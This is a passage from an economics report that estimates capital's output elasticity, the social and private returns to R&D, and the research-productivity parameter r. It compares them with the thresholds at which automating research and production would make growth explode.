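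If human capital accumulates like machines, about 60% of the economy's inputs (weighted by elasticity) can be accumulated, and population fixes only the remaining 40%, which is raw labour. The condition for an explosion becomes rγ > 0.4, where γ now includes the human capital of researchers. Since γ cannot exceed 1, with r at 0.32 the loop gain is at most 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. An explosion requires a gain above 1, so today's economy is not explosive even under these generous assumptions.

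It is generous because the model lets a country turn output into human capital without limit. People can spend only so many years in school, which is why Jones counts longer schooling among the temporary sources of past growth. The split between raw labour and human capital also doesn't matter much for AI, since a machine that can do an engineer's job replaces the engineer's education as well. Automation therefore transfers the whole elasticity of 1 − α to machines, not only the part due to raw labour.

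All of these estimates also require that countries with high investment or slow population growth are not more productive for other reasons. Mankiw and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that in many standard models the level of technology does not affect the saving rate. But good courts and stable government could plausibly raise both productivity and investment. The regression would then attribute some of their benefits to capital and overstate its elasticity. Mankiw and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a variable that changes investment but not productivity, and call finding one a formidable task.

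### The case for a larger effect of capital

Paul Romer had argued earlier, in *Crazy Explanations for the Productivity Slowdown* (1987), that capital's true elasticity was much larger than its income share. His reasons included spillovers of knowledge between firms and gains from more specialised production. He also suggested that labour's elasticity might be low. If it were 0.2, an extra 1% of workers would reduce output per worker by about 0.8%, compared with 0.4% at the usual elasticity of 0.6, so faster growth in the workforce could explain why productivity growth had slowed. Romer (1990), in *Capital, Labor, and Productivity*, later described the underlying conjectures, which were that more capital speeds up technological change and more labour slows it down.

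Jones classes Romer's 1987 theory among the "AK" models, in which the accumulable inputs together have an elasticity of 1, as in the first section's example, Y = AK. Here K stands for physical capital and whatever accumulates alongside it. In these models a permanently higher investment rate raises growth permanently, whereas in Solow's model it raises growth only for a while.

J. Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers (1990), in a working paper published the following year, looked for large spillovers from investment in equipment. They separated machinery from buildings and other investment, using international price surveys to correct for the higher price of machines in poor countries. In their main sample, the 25 countries whose output per worker in 1960 was more than a quarter of the US level, each extra 1% of GDP invested in equipment between 1960 and 1985 went with 0.34 percentage points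 of extra annual growth in output per worker. Other investment had no detectable effect. In a wider sample of 61 countries, the figure for equipment was 0.27.

Japan grew 2.2 percentage points a year faster than the average of the 25 countries, and by this estimate high equipment investment explains more than four-fifths of that lead. De Long and Summers put the social return on equipment, meaning the return to the whole economy, at about 30% a year. Spillovers are plausible because equipment makers accounted for more than half of all research in US manufacturing.

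Even so, the implied elasticity is well below 1. An input's elasticity equals the ratio of its stock's value to annual output, multiplied by its return before depreciation. Suppose equipment is worth half a year's output and depreciates by 15% a year. A 30% return after depreciation is then 45% before it, so the elasticity of equipment is 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.23. That is high for one kind of capital, but buildings would have to contribute more than three times as much to bring the total to 1, and De Long and Summers found little effect from them.

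De Long and Summers used prices to argue that equipment investment causes growth, rather than firms buying more machines because the economy is booming. Machines were relatively cheap in fast-growing countries, whereas they should have been expensive if growth were driving up demand for them. Equipment investment was also related differently to growth from higher productivity than to growth from a larger workforce, which they took as further evidence that machines were the cause. De Long and Summers (1992) repeated the analysis with new data to show that the result did not depend on a lucky choice of equation or on the poorer countries in the sample.

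Auerbach, Hassett and Oliner, in *Reassessing the Social Returns to Equipment Investment*, objected that De Long and Summers had never formally tested Solow's model, and that their informal case against it did not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. Temple and Voth (1998) proposed that industrialisation causes both equipment investment and growth. As education improves, workers move from traditional occupations into modern industry, where they are more productive and use more equipment. If so, a country that bought equipment but lacked educated workers would gain much less than the regression predicts. Their explanation also accounts for the price evidence less directly than the spillover theory does, so the two sides partly failed to address each other's arguments.

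Another way to look for reverse causation is to check which variable moves first. Blomström, Lipsey and Zejan did this in 1996 with five-year averages for a large group of countries. *Capital Accumulation and Growth* (Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli, 2004) reports that they found past growth helped to predict investment, but past investment did not help to predict growth.

### Does higher investment raise growth permanently?

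Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested this prediction of the AK models against changes within countries over time. Investment in durable goods had risen as a share of GDP in most OECD countries since 1950, but growth had not risen with it. Jones estimated that a permanent increase in investment raises growth for only eight to ten years.

US history supports the same conclusion. Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithm of income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The line overestimated actual income per person in 1987 by only about 5%. The test is less precise than this suggests, because annual growth rates fluctuate so much. Average growth was about 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher.

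An elasticity of 1 also conflicts with steady growth because the growth rate would then rise with productivity, A, as Jones mentions in a footnote. With an unchanged investment rate, productivity growth of 1% a year from 1880 to 1987 would have almost tripled A and more than tripled the growth rate. Defenders of the AK model therefore have to treat all technological progress as a by-product of investment.

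Bond and colleagues argue that the tests by Jones and by Blomström and colleagues were biased. Suppose a bad harvest temporarily lowers output. Growth falls that year and rises the next, when output recovers, though the long-run trend is unchanged. In a regression that uses last year's growth to predict this year's, the rebound makes growth look less persistent than it is, which can also bias the coefficient on investment. To avoid this, Bond and colleagues predicted recent growth and investment from older data, including past inflation, trade and government spending. They also allowed each country to have its own long-run growth rate, so that good institutions alone could not produce the result.

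A study of annual data for 98 countries from 1960 to 1998 found that investment raises long-run growth. In one set of estimates, a country investing 21.6% of its GDP grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster than one investing 13.5%, and about 2 points faster than one investing 7.9%. The effect was also positive in estimates that allowed each country its own growth rate.

This revives the case for a large capital effect, but perhaps only for poorer countries. The published version, *Capital accumulation and growth* (Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli, 2010), used data from 75 countries up to 2000. The effect held among non-OECD countries but not among OECD members. One explanation is that poorer countries import existing technology along with foreign machines, and so catch up faster when they invest more. Rich countries already use most of that technology. If this is right, the coefficient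 measures the spread of known ideas and is weak evidence about α for the world as a whole, which can't import technology from elsewhere.

If new machines raise productivity because their makers do research, that benefit is already included in r, the returns to research effort. Including it in α as well would count it twice and exaggerate the feedback from output to capital to research. For the conditions in the previous section, α should include only what extra machines produce with existing technology. Income shares come closer to measuring this than cross-country growth regressions do.

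### Returns to scale and the fixed factor

Calculating α as one minus labour's elasticity assumes constant returns to scale. Susanto Basu and John Fernald tested this assumption for US industries in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (1997) and found that a typical industry has constant or slightly decreasing returns. Their estimates rose when they combined industries into larger groups. They explained that inputs can shift in a boom towards industries where they produce more, which raises total output by more than any one industry's returns would suggest. Large economies of scale within a typical industry therefore seem unlikely.

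Slightly decreasing returns would not prevent an explosion under full automation, because Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for the returns to accumulable inputs is only 0.68. If land and natural resources account for 10% of inputs and accumulable inputs for the rest, returns to scale would have to fall below about 0.76 to rule out an explosion. Doubling every input, including land, would then raise output by less than 70%. Basu and Fernald's results do not suggest returns that low.

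The share of the fixed factor, land and natural resources, is harder to measure than labour's. All non-labour income in US nonfarm businesses is 47% of output. This is an upper limit on the share of land and resources in those businesses, but it is too high to be useful because it exceeds 0.32. Trammell and Korinek cite a share below 5% for natural resources. Land under buildings is easy to miss because owners usually receive one payment for the building and the site together, so 5% to 10% is a reasonable range for land and resources combined. Kremer's figure of a third applies to farming societies, where land was far more important.

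### What the range can change

A plausible range for the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.5 to 0.65. Labour's measured share of US income is 0.53. Adjusting for a 20% markup would raise the estimate to 0.64, and counting missing intangible capital would lower it to about 0.5. That leaves 0.35 to 0.5 for α, including 0.05 to 0.1 for land and resources. A value near 0.6 is defensible only if α includes human capital, and the evidence for a value near 1 is weak, at least in rich countries.

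The next table evaluates the conditions from the previous section at both ends of the range. It keeps r at 0.32 and capital's share in research at 0.1, treats land as part of capital, and assumes population growth of 1% a year where a condition depends on it.

| Outcome | Labour's elasticity 0.50 | Labour's elasticity 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop gain in today's economy | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Long-run growth in income per person if machines do all research | 1.8% a year | 1.0% a year |
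| Share of tasks that machines must take over, in production and research alike, for an explosion | 59% | 66% |
| Machines do all research and half of production | Explosive | Just short of explosive |

Today's economy is far from the threshold for explosive growth at either end of the range. If automation advances equally in production and research, machines would have to take over most tasks before growth exploded. The value chosen within the range can change the result in borderline cases, such as the last row. Moving across the range to 0.50 also nearly doubles the growth from fully automated research, because it puts the economy closer to the threshold.

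Even this overstates how much α matters, because estimates of r depend on it too. Suppose output and capital grow by 3% a year, labour by 1% and research effort by 4%. If α is 0.35, productivity grows by 1.3% a year and r is about 0.33. If α is 0.5, capital accounts for more of the growth, so productivity grows by only 1% and r is 0.25. But r/(1−α) is 0.5 in both cases. Whenever capital grows as fast as output, this ratio equals growth in output per worker divided by growth in research effort, whatever α is. The loop gain and the required automation share depend on r and α only through this ratio, so an error in α cancels out if r was estimated using the same α. It doesn't cancel out in the table, which takes r from one study and α from another.

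Under full automation, the errors no longer cancel, because a higher α lowers the estimate of r but doesn't change the threshold, which is now the fixed factor's share rather than 1 − α. Still, even an r of 0.25 is at least two and a half times a fixed share of 5% to 10%. The fixed share matters more if productivity grows at a constant rate regardless of research. In the earlier example, with productivity growth of 1% a year, raising the share from 5% to 10% would cut output growth from 20% to 10% a year. Output growth would pass Davidson's benchmark of 30% only if the share were below about 3.3%.

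## How much output responds to research spending

The conditions for an explosion also depend on r, the long-run percentage rise in productivity for each 1% rise in research effort. One way to estimate r is to treat research as another kind of capital and measure how much more firms, industries or countries produce when they have more of it. Economists have published well over a thousand such estimates. Nearly all are too small for growth to explode if machines took over research but no other work, even though research appears to be one of the best investments an economy can make.

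### Treating research as capital

Zvi Griliches set out the standard method in 1979. Old research can still raise output today, so the economist adds up past research spending and subtracts depreciation, as statisticians do for machines. Let Z be this research stock, R the year's research spending after inflation, and δ the rate at which old knowledge loses its value. Then

Z this year = (1 − δ) × Z last year + R

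The stock joins capital and labour in the production function:

Y = B Z^θ K^α L^(1−α)

Total factor productivity, A, is now B Z^θ, where Z is the research stock and B is the part of productivity that research does not explain. The exponent θ is the elasticity of output with respect to the research stock. If θ is 0.07, a firm with a 10% larger stock produces about 0.7% more with the same workers and machines. A regression estimates θ the same way it estimates α.

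Most studies assume that δ is 15% a year, but Hall notes in *Measuring the Returns to R&D* that the true rate varies and responds to competition. The choice of δ hardly affects θ, because when spending grows steadily, a different δ changes every firm's stock by about the same percentage and so leaves the percentage differences between firms about the same.

The assumed depreciation rate matters more for the rate of return, which is the extra annual output from one more pound of research stock. The return equals the elasticity θ divided by the ratio of the stock to output. Frontier Economics' *Rate of Return to Investment in R&D* (2023), a review for the British government, gives the example of manufacturers in the United Kingdom, which spend about 5.2% of output on research. With 15% depreciation, their stock is about seven times annual spending, or 36% of output. An elasticity of 0.07 then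 implies a return of 0.07/0.36, or 19%. If knowledge depreciated twice as fast, the stock would be half as large and the return about twice as high.

This is a private return, the gain to the firm that pays for the research. The social return also counts the effects on everyone else. Other firms may learn from a discovery, which raises the social return, or lose customers to the inventor, which lowers it.

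### The threshold for the elasticity

In the long run, θ plays the role of r. If research spending grows at a steady rate, the stock grows at that rate too, and productivity grows θ times as fast (with B constant). That ratio of growth rates is how the first section defined r. If knowledge never depreciates, the research-stock model is even a special case of the research equation. Differentiating A = Z^θ gives

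dA/dt = θ A^(1−1/θ) R

so λ is 1, β is 1/θ, and r is again θ.

Now suppose that machines do all research while people keep their present role in production. Both K and Z then grow when people reinvest output, so the accumulable inputs have a combined elasticity of θ + α. Growth explodes only if

θ + α > 1

This is the earlier condition, rγ > 1 − α, with capital's share in research, γ, equal to 1. Labour's elasticity is probably between 0.5 and 0.65, so θ would have to exceed a value in that range.

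The θ in this condition must describe the whole economy. If every firm increases its research stock by 1%, each firm benefits from its own extra research and from everyone else's. So θ is the sum of two estimated elasticities, one for a firm's own research and one for research outside the firm.

### Firms and industries

Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2010), in a survey also called *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, concluded that private returns are strongly positive and somewhat higher than the returns to ordinary capital. They put the typical elasticity at about 0.08 and the typical private return at 20% to 30%.

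Later meta-analyses, which combine many studies statistically, produced lower figures. *R&D and productivity in OECD firms and industries* (Ugur, Trushin and colleagues, 2016) collected 1,253 estimates from 65 studies. It used all the estimates in each study, not just the preferred one, and found effects that were positive but smaller and more varied than earlier reviews reported. An earlier version with almost the same data (Ugur, Trushin and colleagues, 2015) put the average elasticity at 0.079 in comparisons between firms or industries and 0.057 in studies that followed the same ones over time, and the average private return at 11.7%.

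Both kinds of elasticity have weaknesses. A comparison between firms may include the effects of good management in the estimated effect of research. Following one firm over time removes the effect of any lasting advantage it has, but magnifies errors in the data, which tends to push the estimate towards zero.

These averages already include a correction for publication bias. A study with little data gives an imprecise estimate, which is statistically significant only if it is large. If authors and journals prefer significant results, imprecise studies tend to report larger effects than precise ones. Ugur and colleagues tested for this by regressing the estimates on their standard errors and found substantial bias in all three groups. The same regression roughly estimates the effect that a perfectly precise study would find.

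Frontier Economics repeated the exercise with studies published up to 2021. Correcting for bias lowered the average private return from 24% to 14% and the average elasticity from 0.095 to about 0.07, although the bias in the elasticities was not statistically significant. The correction may go too far. Some of the very high estimates could be genuine, because a project can earn many times its cost but can't lose more than that cost.

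Both corrected returns, 11.7% and 14%, are below the usual 15% depreciation rate. Since these are returns before depreciation, they imply that the average firm loses money on research. More likely, the estimates are too low. Studies that estimate the return directly usually count all of a year's spending as an addition to the stock of knowledge, although much of it replaces knowledge that has lost its value. If spending grows by 10% a year and knowledge depreciates by 15%, replacement takes 60% of the budget, and the true return is 2.5 times the estimate. These studies also tend to look for effects within a year, but many projects take longer to pay off.

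Elasticities avoid the replacement problem because they use the stock, but they have other errors. Researchers and laboratories are usually already counted in a firm's measured labour and capital, so θ captures only what they add beyond ordinary workers and machines. Studies that correct for this double counting report elasticities 0.02 to 0.03 higher. Success can also lead a firm to spend more on research, which biases θ upward. Studies that try to isolate changes in research not caused by success report elasticities 0.04 to 0.05 lower, though their methods depend on finding a suitable outside cause.

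Ugur and colleagues found larger elasticities among research-intensive firms, and suggested that higher prices might explain some of the difference. A drug company with a new patent can use its market power to raise prices, which increases its revenue without producing more per worker. This extra revenue would not carry over to the economy as a whole.

At the industry level, Frontier Economics found an average elasticity of about 0.07 and a return of 12%, nearly the same as for firms. Industry figures include the benefits of firms learning from each other, which may raise them, but exclude the gains firms make by taking customers from one another, which could cancel the increase. They also exclude the benefits of knowledge that spreads to other industries.

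### Spillovers between firms

To measure spillovers, economists build a second stock from the research of all other firms, giving more weight to those a firm is likely to learn from. According to *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?* (Ugur, Awaworyi Churchill and Luong, 2018), Griliches concluded in 1992 that this outside research had an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.20, compared with about 0.1 for a firm's own research. He warned that selective publication might have inflated the results.

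In a revised version of that paper, Ugur, Awaworyi Churchill and Luong (2019) combined 983 estimates for outside research with 501 for own research, from 60 studies of firms, industries and countries. After correcting for publication bias, they found an elasticity of 0.073 for own research. For outside research, they found an elasticity of 0.069 in studies of knowledge spillovers, many of which give more weight to firms with similar technology. Adding the two gives an economy-wide θ of about 0.14.

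The effect was indistinguishable from zero in studies that weighted outside research by purchases or imports. Those studies capture a different kind of spillover, which arises when a supplier improves its product by more than it raises the price. The customer then appears more productive without having learned anything.

Much of this evidence is weak. Ugur and colleagues calculated which estimates came from studies precise enough to detect the average effect at least 80% of the time. Only 41% of the knowledge-spillover estimates qualified, and their weighted average was 0.009. For own research, 73% qualified, with an average of 0.029. These averages give the most weight to the most precise estimates, but with a large sample, an estimate can be precise even if it relies on a poor measure of who learns from whom. Frontier Economics therefore gives more attention to a few studies with carefully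 built measures.

The best known of these measures comes from Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), who separated firms that use similar technology from firms that sell similar products. Firms with similar patents don't always compete for customers, so the study could estimate knowledge gains separately from lost sales. *The fruits of R&D* (Donselaar and Koopmans, 2016) reports that its estimates average 0.046 for own research and 0.307 for outside research. Lucking and co-authors (2019) applied the method to US firms from 1985 to 2015 and found that knowledge gains far exceeded lost sales. The social return was 57.7%, and the private return was 13.6%.

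Goodridge and co-authors (2017) estimated elasticities of 0.04 to 0.07 for own research and 0.21 to 0.25 for outside research. Like Lucking's, their figures imply a social return around four times the private one. Frontier Economics recommends a more cautious ratio of two, because the data are poor and other studies find smaller spillovers.

### Countries

National data include spillovers between all the firms in a country. Coe and Helpman (1995) related productivity in 21 OECD countries and Israel to domestic and foreign research stocks. For the foreign stock, they weighted each trading partner's research by its share of the country's imports, on the theory that knowledge arrives with traded goods. Donselaar and Koopmans calculate that the paper's domestic elasticities average 0.133. They put the foreign average at 0.054, leaving out equations in which the effect varies with how much a country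 imports.

Many later studies used the same framework with other countries, weights or statistical methods. A 2009 update by Coe and co-authors has average elasticities of 0.103 for domestic research and 0.142 for foreign research. Across 15 country-level studies, Donselaar and Koopmans find averages of 0.135 and 0.154. For the world as a whole, all research is domestic, so the relevant figure is the sum of these last two averages, about 0.29.

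The domestic elasticity is much higher in the G7 countries than elsewhere, which makes sense if large economies keep more of the benefit of their research. Adding human capital to the regression lowers the estimate substantially, which suggests that estimates without it include some of the effects of education. Donselaar and Koopmans's best guesses for countries outside the G7 are 0.06 for domestic business research and 0.03 for public research, though few studies had looked at the latter.

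The foreign elasticities are harder to interpret. Wolfgang Keller (1998) replaced the actual import shares with random numbers and still found a positive effect of foreign research, often a larger one. So the regressions do not show that countries gain knowledge through imports. Productivity and research both rose over time in most countries, so almost any weighted sum of foreign research rises with productivity. Ugur and colleagues' corrected elasticities for countries are lower, at 0.060 for domestic research and 0.058 for spillovers.

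### Social rates of return

Benjamin Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid having to trace spillovers by considering the economy as a whole. US output per person grows by about 1.8% a year, and research costs about 2.7% of GDP. If research is responsible for all of this growth, then stopping it for one year would save 2.7% of GDP once, but would leave the country 1.8% poorer in every later year than it would have been. The return on that year's research would therefore be 1.8/2.7, or 67% a year.

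Business stealing and imitation cancel out because only total growth enters the calculation. The calculation's weakness is its assumption that measured research causes all growth. Some growth comes from learning on the job, new machines or other countries' research, and new ideas take time to spread. Official output figures also omit some benefits, such as better health. Jones and Summers examine these adjustments and still find benefits many times larger than the costs. But the 67% return is an average over all research. The return on an extra dollar is λ times that, or about 33% if λ is 0.5.

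In a 2023 study, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens looked for direct evidence of how US government research spending affects productivity. They examined postwar changes in the research budgets of five large federal agencies and kept only those that politicians had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. Productivity rose in the years after increases in non-defence research spending, by enough to imply a social return of 140% to 210%.

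These returns seem inconsistent with 67%, but they apply to only part of US research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, reconcile the two results, and Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, sets out the arithmetic:

| Type of research | Share of postwar US research | Social return |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 54% | 55% |
| Defence | 26% | 25% |
| Non-defence public | 20% | 175% |
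| Weighted average | | 71% |

The 55% comes from Bloom and co-authors, and the 175% is the midpoint of Fieldhouse and Mertens's range. Replacing the midpoint with either end of that range changes the average to 64% or 78%. The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ so much, but it is partly luck, since the 67% depends on how much growth one attributes to research.

### Why a high return can go with a small elasticity

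Research can have a very high return but a small elasticity because economies spend so little on it. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the effect of the research increases that Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. If Congress funded them fully, the non-defence part alone would eventually add more than $40 billion to output in a single year, which exceeds the cost of all the act's research provisions over a decade. Yet the total gain in productivity would be only 0.2% to 0.4%.

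The rate of return depends on the size of the research budget, but the condition for an explosion does not. Jones and Summers's calculation can be converted into an elasticity to show this. Their 1.8% growth includes the contribution of additional capital, which the condition already counts through α. If labour's elasticity is 0.6, productivity itself grows by 0.6 × 1.8%, or 1.08% a year, and the return on research falls to 1.08/2.7, or 40%. Suppose that research effort grows by 4% a year and that knowledge never depreciates. All past research, valued at today's cost, then equals 25 years of current spending, or 67.5% of GDP. Multiplying this by the 40% return gives

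θ = (1.08/2.7) × (2.7/4) = 1.08/4 = 0.27

The 2.7% cancels, and what remains is the naive estimate of r, productivity growth divided by research growth. If the United States achieved the same growth with a tenth of the research budget, the return would be 400%, but θ would still be 0.27.

A high return is also weak evidence of how quickly ideas become harder to find. When β is positive, a country that stops research for a year makes up part of the loss later, because the easier discoveries are still available. With β = 3 and productivity growth of 1% a year, the gap closes by about 3% a year, which lowers the 67% return only to about 64%. With β = 0.2, the return hardly falls. But if λ is 1, r is 0.33 when β = 3 and 5 when β = 0.2. A social return of around 65% is therefore compatible with an r well below the threshold and with one far above it. The figure of 0.27 relies on the further assumption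 that growth has been steady.

### The estimates against the threshold

The next table sums the elasticities for own and outside research and compares the total with the threshold. It uses both ends of the range for α from the previous section, 0.35 and 0.5. These values treat land as capital, which makes the condition slightly too easy to meet.

| Estimates | Own or domestic | Outside or foreign | θ | θ + α, if α = 0.35 | θ + α, if α = 0.5 |
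|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugur and colleagues, precise estimates only | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Ugur and colleagues, all estimates | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Donselaar and Koopmans, country studies | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Bloom and co-authors | 0.046 | 0.307 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Of the 38 studies that Donselaar and Koopmans list, only two have average elasticities that add up to more than 0.5. The total is 0.57 in Mendi (2007), which uses data on 16 OECD countries, and 0.56 in Branstetter (2001), which studies Japanese and US firms. Either total would meet the condition if α were 0.5, but not if it were 0.4. Neither is corrected for publication bias.

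These regressions could miss an important part of the benefit. Many of them include a separate constant for each year, to remove the effects of booms and recessions. A discovery that helps every firm or country equally, such as the transistor, raises the constant and not θ. Basic science may work largely this way. Estimates from total productivity growth avoid this problem, which may partly explain why the r of 0.32 in the earlier examples is more than twice the 0.14 from the meta-analysis. But they can attribute growth to research when it had other causes.

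In studies without yearly constants, the measure of research matters more. Some studies count researchers and others measure spending, as Erdil and colleagues describe. Suppose spending grows by 4% a year after inflation, but half of that growth only covers rising salaries. If productivity grows by 1%, the elasticity is 0.25 with respect to spending and 0.5 with respect to research effort. A research stock built from spending adjusted for general inflation can therefore understate r considerably. Donselaar and Koopmans note that only some studies use a price index specific to research.

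With a labour elasticity of 0.6, the threshold would be reached only if the true value were more than four times the meta-analysis figure, or twice the country-level figure. An error of a factor of two is quite possible. Still, the research-stock evidence points against an explosion from automating research alone.

If machines also do all the work in production, θ has to exceed only the share of land and natural resources, about 0.05 to 0.10. A θ of 0.14 is above that range, the elasticity of 0.07 for own research without spillovers is inside it, and the 0.04 from the precise estimates is below it. However, with research growing by 4% a year, a θ of 0.04 would account for productivity growth of only about 0.15% a year. If θ is that low, most of the growth of the past century must have come from something else.

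## Returns to research effort in the whole US economy

Another way to estimate r is to compare productivity growth in a whole economy with the growth of its research effort. This fully counts discoveries that help every firm equally, which many research-stock regressions miss. The r of 0.32 in the earlier examples comes from the best-known comparison, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Other methods give slightly lower values with much the same data. But a different way of counting researchers can double r or more, which might be enough to change the conclusion about automating research alone.

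### The fall in research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers. They tested whether this ratio has been constant, as Romer's model assumes.

The growth rates of A are averages for each decade. From 1950 they come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for private business, with the contribution of research added back. The figures for the 1930s and 1940s come from the economist Robert Gordon.

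The measure of research effort is total investment in intellectual property, from the national accounts, divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of such people the money could hire. Most of the investment is research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth had fallen by a factor of 1.8 over the same period, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold (23 × 1.8), or 5.1% a year. The fall paused in the 1990s, when productivity growth briefly recovered.

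### From the fall to an estimate of β

In the research equation, growing research effort pushes productivity's growth rate up by λ g_R a year, and diminishing returns push it down by β g_A a year. If d is the net rate at which productivity growth has been falling, then d = β g_A − λ g_R, and so

β = (λ g_R + d) / g_A

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1. The numerator is then the rate at which research productivity falls, which is 5.1% (4.3% from the growth of research plus 0.8% from the slowdown). Their estimate of β is 3.1, which implies that A grew by about 1.6% a year, and r is 1/3.1, or 0.32. Dividing the growth rates, 1.6 by 4.3, would give 0.38. This simple ratio is higher because it assumes steady growth, whereas the formula includes the slowdown as further evidence of diminishing returns.

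The assumption about λ affects β much more than r. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 in the formula increases β from 1.0 to 1.8 and r from 0.20 to 0.28.

Erdil and colleagues point out that the formula is exact only for growth rates at a single moment, and annual productivity figures are too erratic to estimate those rates. Averaging growth over decades biases β by a few per cent when the decades are most of a century apart. This bias hardly matters here, but they advise against the method in general because the bias can be larger with other data.

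A β of 3.1 means that each time productivity doubles, the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain falls to less than an eighth of its previous level. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the 2017 version, questions whether percentage growth is the right benchmark. The percentage improvement per researcher fell by a factor of 41. Because productivity rose about 3.3-fold, the absolute improvement per researcher fell by less, a factor of about 12.

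### Seeds, medicine and firms

National figures cannot test models in which the number of products grows with population, because research productivity could stay constant for each product while falling for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at narrower cases, where they could match a measure of progress to the research behind it.

| Case | Average change in research productivity |
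|---|---|
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | −5.1% a year |
| Crop yields (corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat) | About −5% a year |
| Reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease | About −5% a year |
| Firms in Compustat, a database of listed companies | About −10% a year on average, with declines in more than 85% of firms |

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in computer chips. They acknowledge that their firm data are of lower quality than their case studies, and the case studies may not be typical. They had to drop several possible case studies because they could not identify all the relevant research. One was the falling price of light, which depended on better generators as well as better bulbs.

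The cases are strong evidence against constant research productivity within products, but they provide little evidence about r for the whole economy. A field's research productivity can fall quickly because β is high or because the field has advanced quickly at a modest β. The formula separates these causes by dividing the decline by the field's rate of progress.

### Four ways to fit the research equation

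Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US data in their survey of estimation methods. The simplest method estimates r by dividing the growth rate of productivity by that of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27.

This ratio can be far from the true r when λ and β are small. Suppose λ is 0.1, β is 0.2 and research effort grows by 5% a year. The true r is 0.5, so productivity growth should eventually settle at 2.5%. But if it starts at 5%, it will still be about 4.6% after 20 years, and dividing its average over those years by the growth rate of research effort will give an r of 0.95.

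Linear regression, which the first section described, uses year-to-year changes as well as the averages, but it cannot handle the years in which US productivity fell. Longer intervals would eliminate the negative growth rates but would leave fewer observations, and research effort would vary too much within each interval for its average to be a good summary.

Maximum likelihood avoids this problem by adding random shocks to the research equation, so that productivity can fall in a bad year. The equation then gives the probability of the observed productivity series for any values of β, λ and the size of the shocks, and a computer searches for the values that maximize this probability. The economist has to decide how the shocks behave, and this choice can change the estimates substantially. In the version that Erdil and colleagues applied to the US data, extra research has the same effect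 as extra time. If R^λ/A^β doubles, one year has the effect of two, so the expected progress doubles and the typical random deviation grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

Bayesian updating starts from a probability distribution for the parameters, chosen before looking at the data, and gives more weight to the values that predict the data well. With plenty of data it gives nearly the same answer as maximum likelihood, but it also works with very little. Erdil and colleagues start from a distribution in which r has a 90% chance of lying between 0.027 and 37.5, a 1,400-fold range. In four examples from software, a single observation of long-run progress narrowed the range to between 3-fold and 13-fold. But with so little data, the result depends heavily on the initial distribution.

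The US data cover enough years to use maximum likelihood estimation. The next table compares the results with the earlier estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | β | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 3.1 | 1 (assumed) | 0.32 |
| Ratio of growth rates, 1948–2014 | – | – | 0.27 |
| Maximum likelihood, 1948–2014 | 5.42 (2.51) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.25 |

### Why the US data cannot separate λ from β

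The three values of r are close together, but the standard errors for β and λ are very large. The usual 95% intervals run from about 0.5 to 10.3 for β and from −0.3 to 2.9 for λ, where a negative λ would mean that more research slows discovery.

As the first section explained, research effort and productivity are so closely correlated (0.974) that the 67 years of data carry only about as much information as three. If productivity had grown by exactly 1.41% every year and research effort by 5.15%, any pair with β equal to 3.65 times λ would have fitted the data perfectly, so a λ of 0.3 with a β of 1.1 would have done as well as a λ of 1.3 with a β of 4.7. A sudden burst of research would help to show which pair is right, but US research effort rose too smoothly.

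The ratio r is easier to estimate. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and λ was negative in six of them. Including those six gives r a standard error of 17.4, which is meaningless because r becomes very large whenever β is near zero. Without them, the median r is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056, which suggests a range of about 0.14 to 0.36.

A more basic problem is that the data are compatible with a λ of zero, which would mean that research has no effect. Erdil and colleagues tested this and obtained a p-value of 0.13, meaning that if research had no effect, chance alone would produce evidence at least this strong about 13% of the time. The resampling gives about 6%. Economists usually want less than 5%. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the US series are only weak evidence that this measure of research influences productivity, and that anyone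 who believes it does must have other reasons.

Other evidence also suggests that research raises productivity, including Fieldhouse and Mertens's finding that productivity rose after increases in federal research spending unrelated to the state of the economy. A p-value of 0.13 does not show that research is ineffective. With the equivalent of three observations, the test could easily miss a large effect, and the best estimate of λ is above 1.

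Erdil and colleagues regard the estimate of r and the finding of a large β as reliable if λ is well above zero and the series measure the right things. The correlation therefore matters little for the explosion threshold, though forecasts of how fast growth would accelerate become less reliable. The correlation also means that the US series cannot independently prove that growth comes from research.

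### What counts as research

The growth of research effort is the denominator in the ratio of growth rates used to estimate r, so an error in measuring that growth makes r wrong too. The series that Bloom and colleagues use includes films and music, and counts a graduate in 1949 the same as one in 2015. It also leaves out foreign research, which raises US productivity too. Alexey Guzey and co-authors argued in 2021 that other reasonable measures would change the findings, especially for computer chips. Erdil and colleagues think the weak statistical connection between research and productivity strengthens this criticism.

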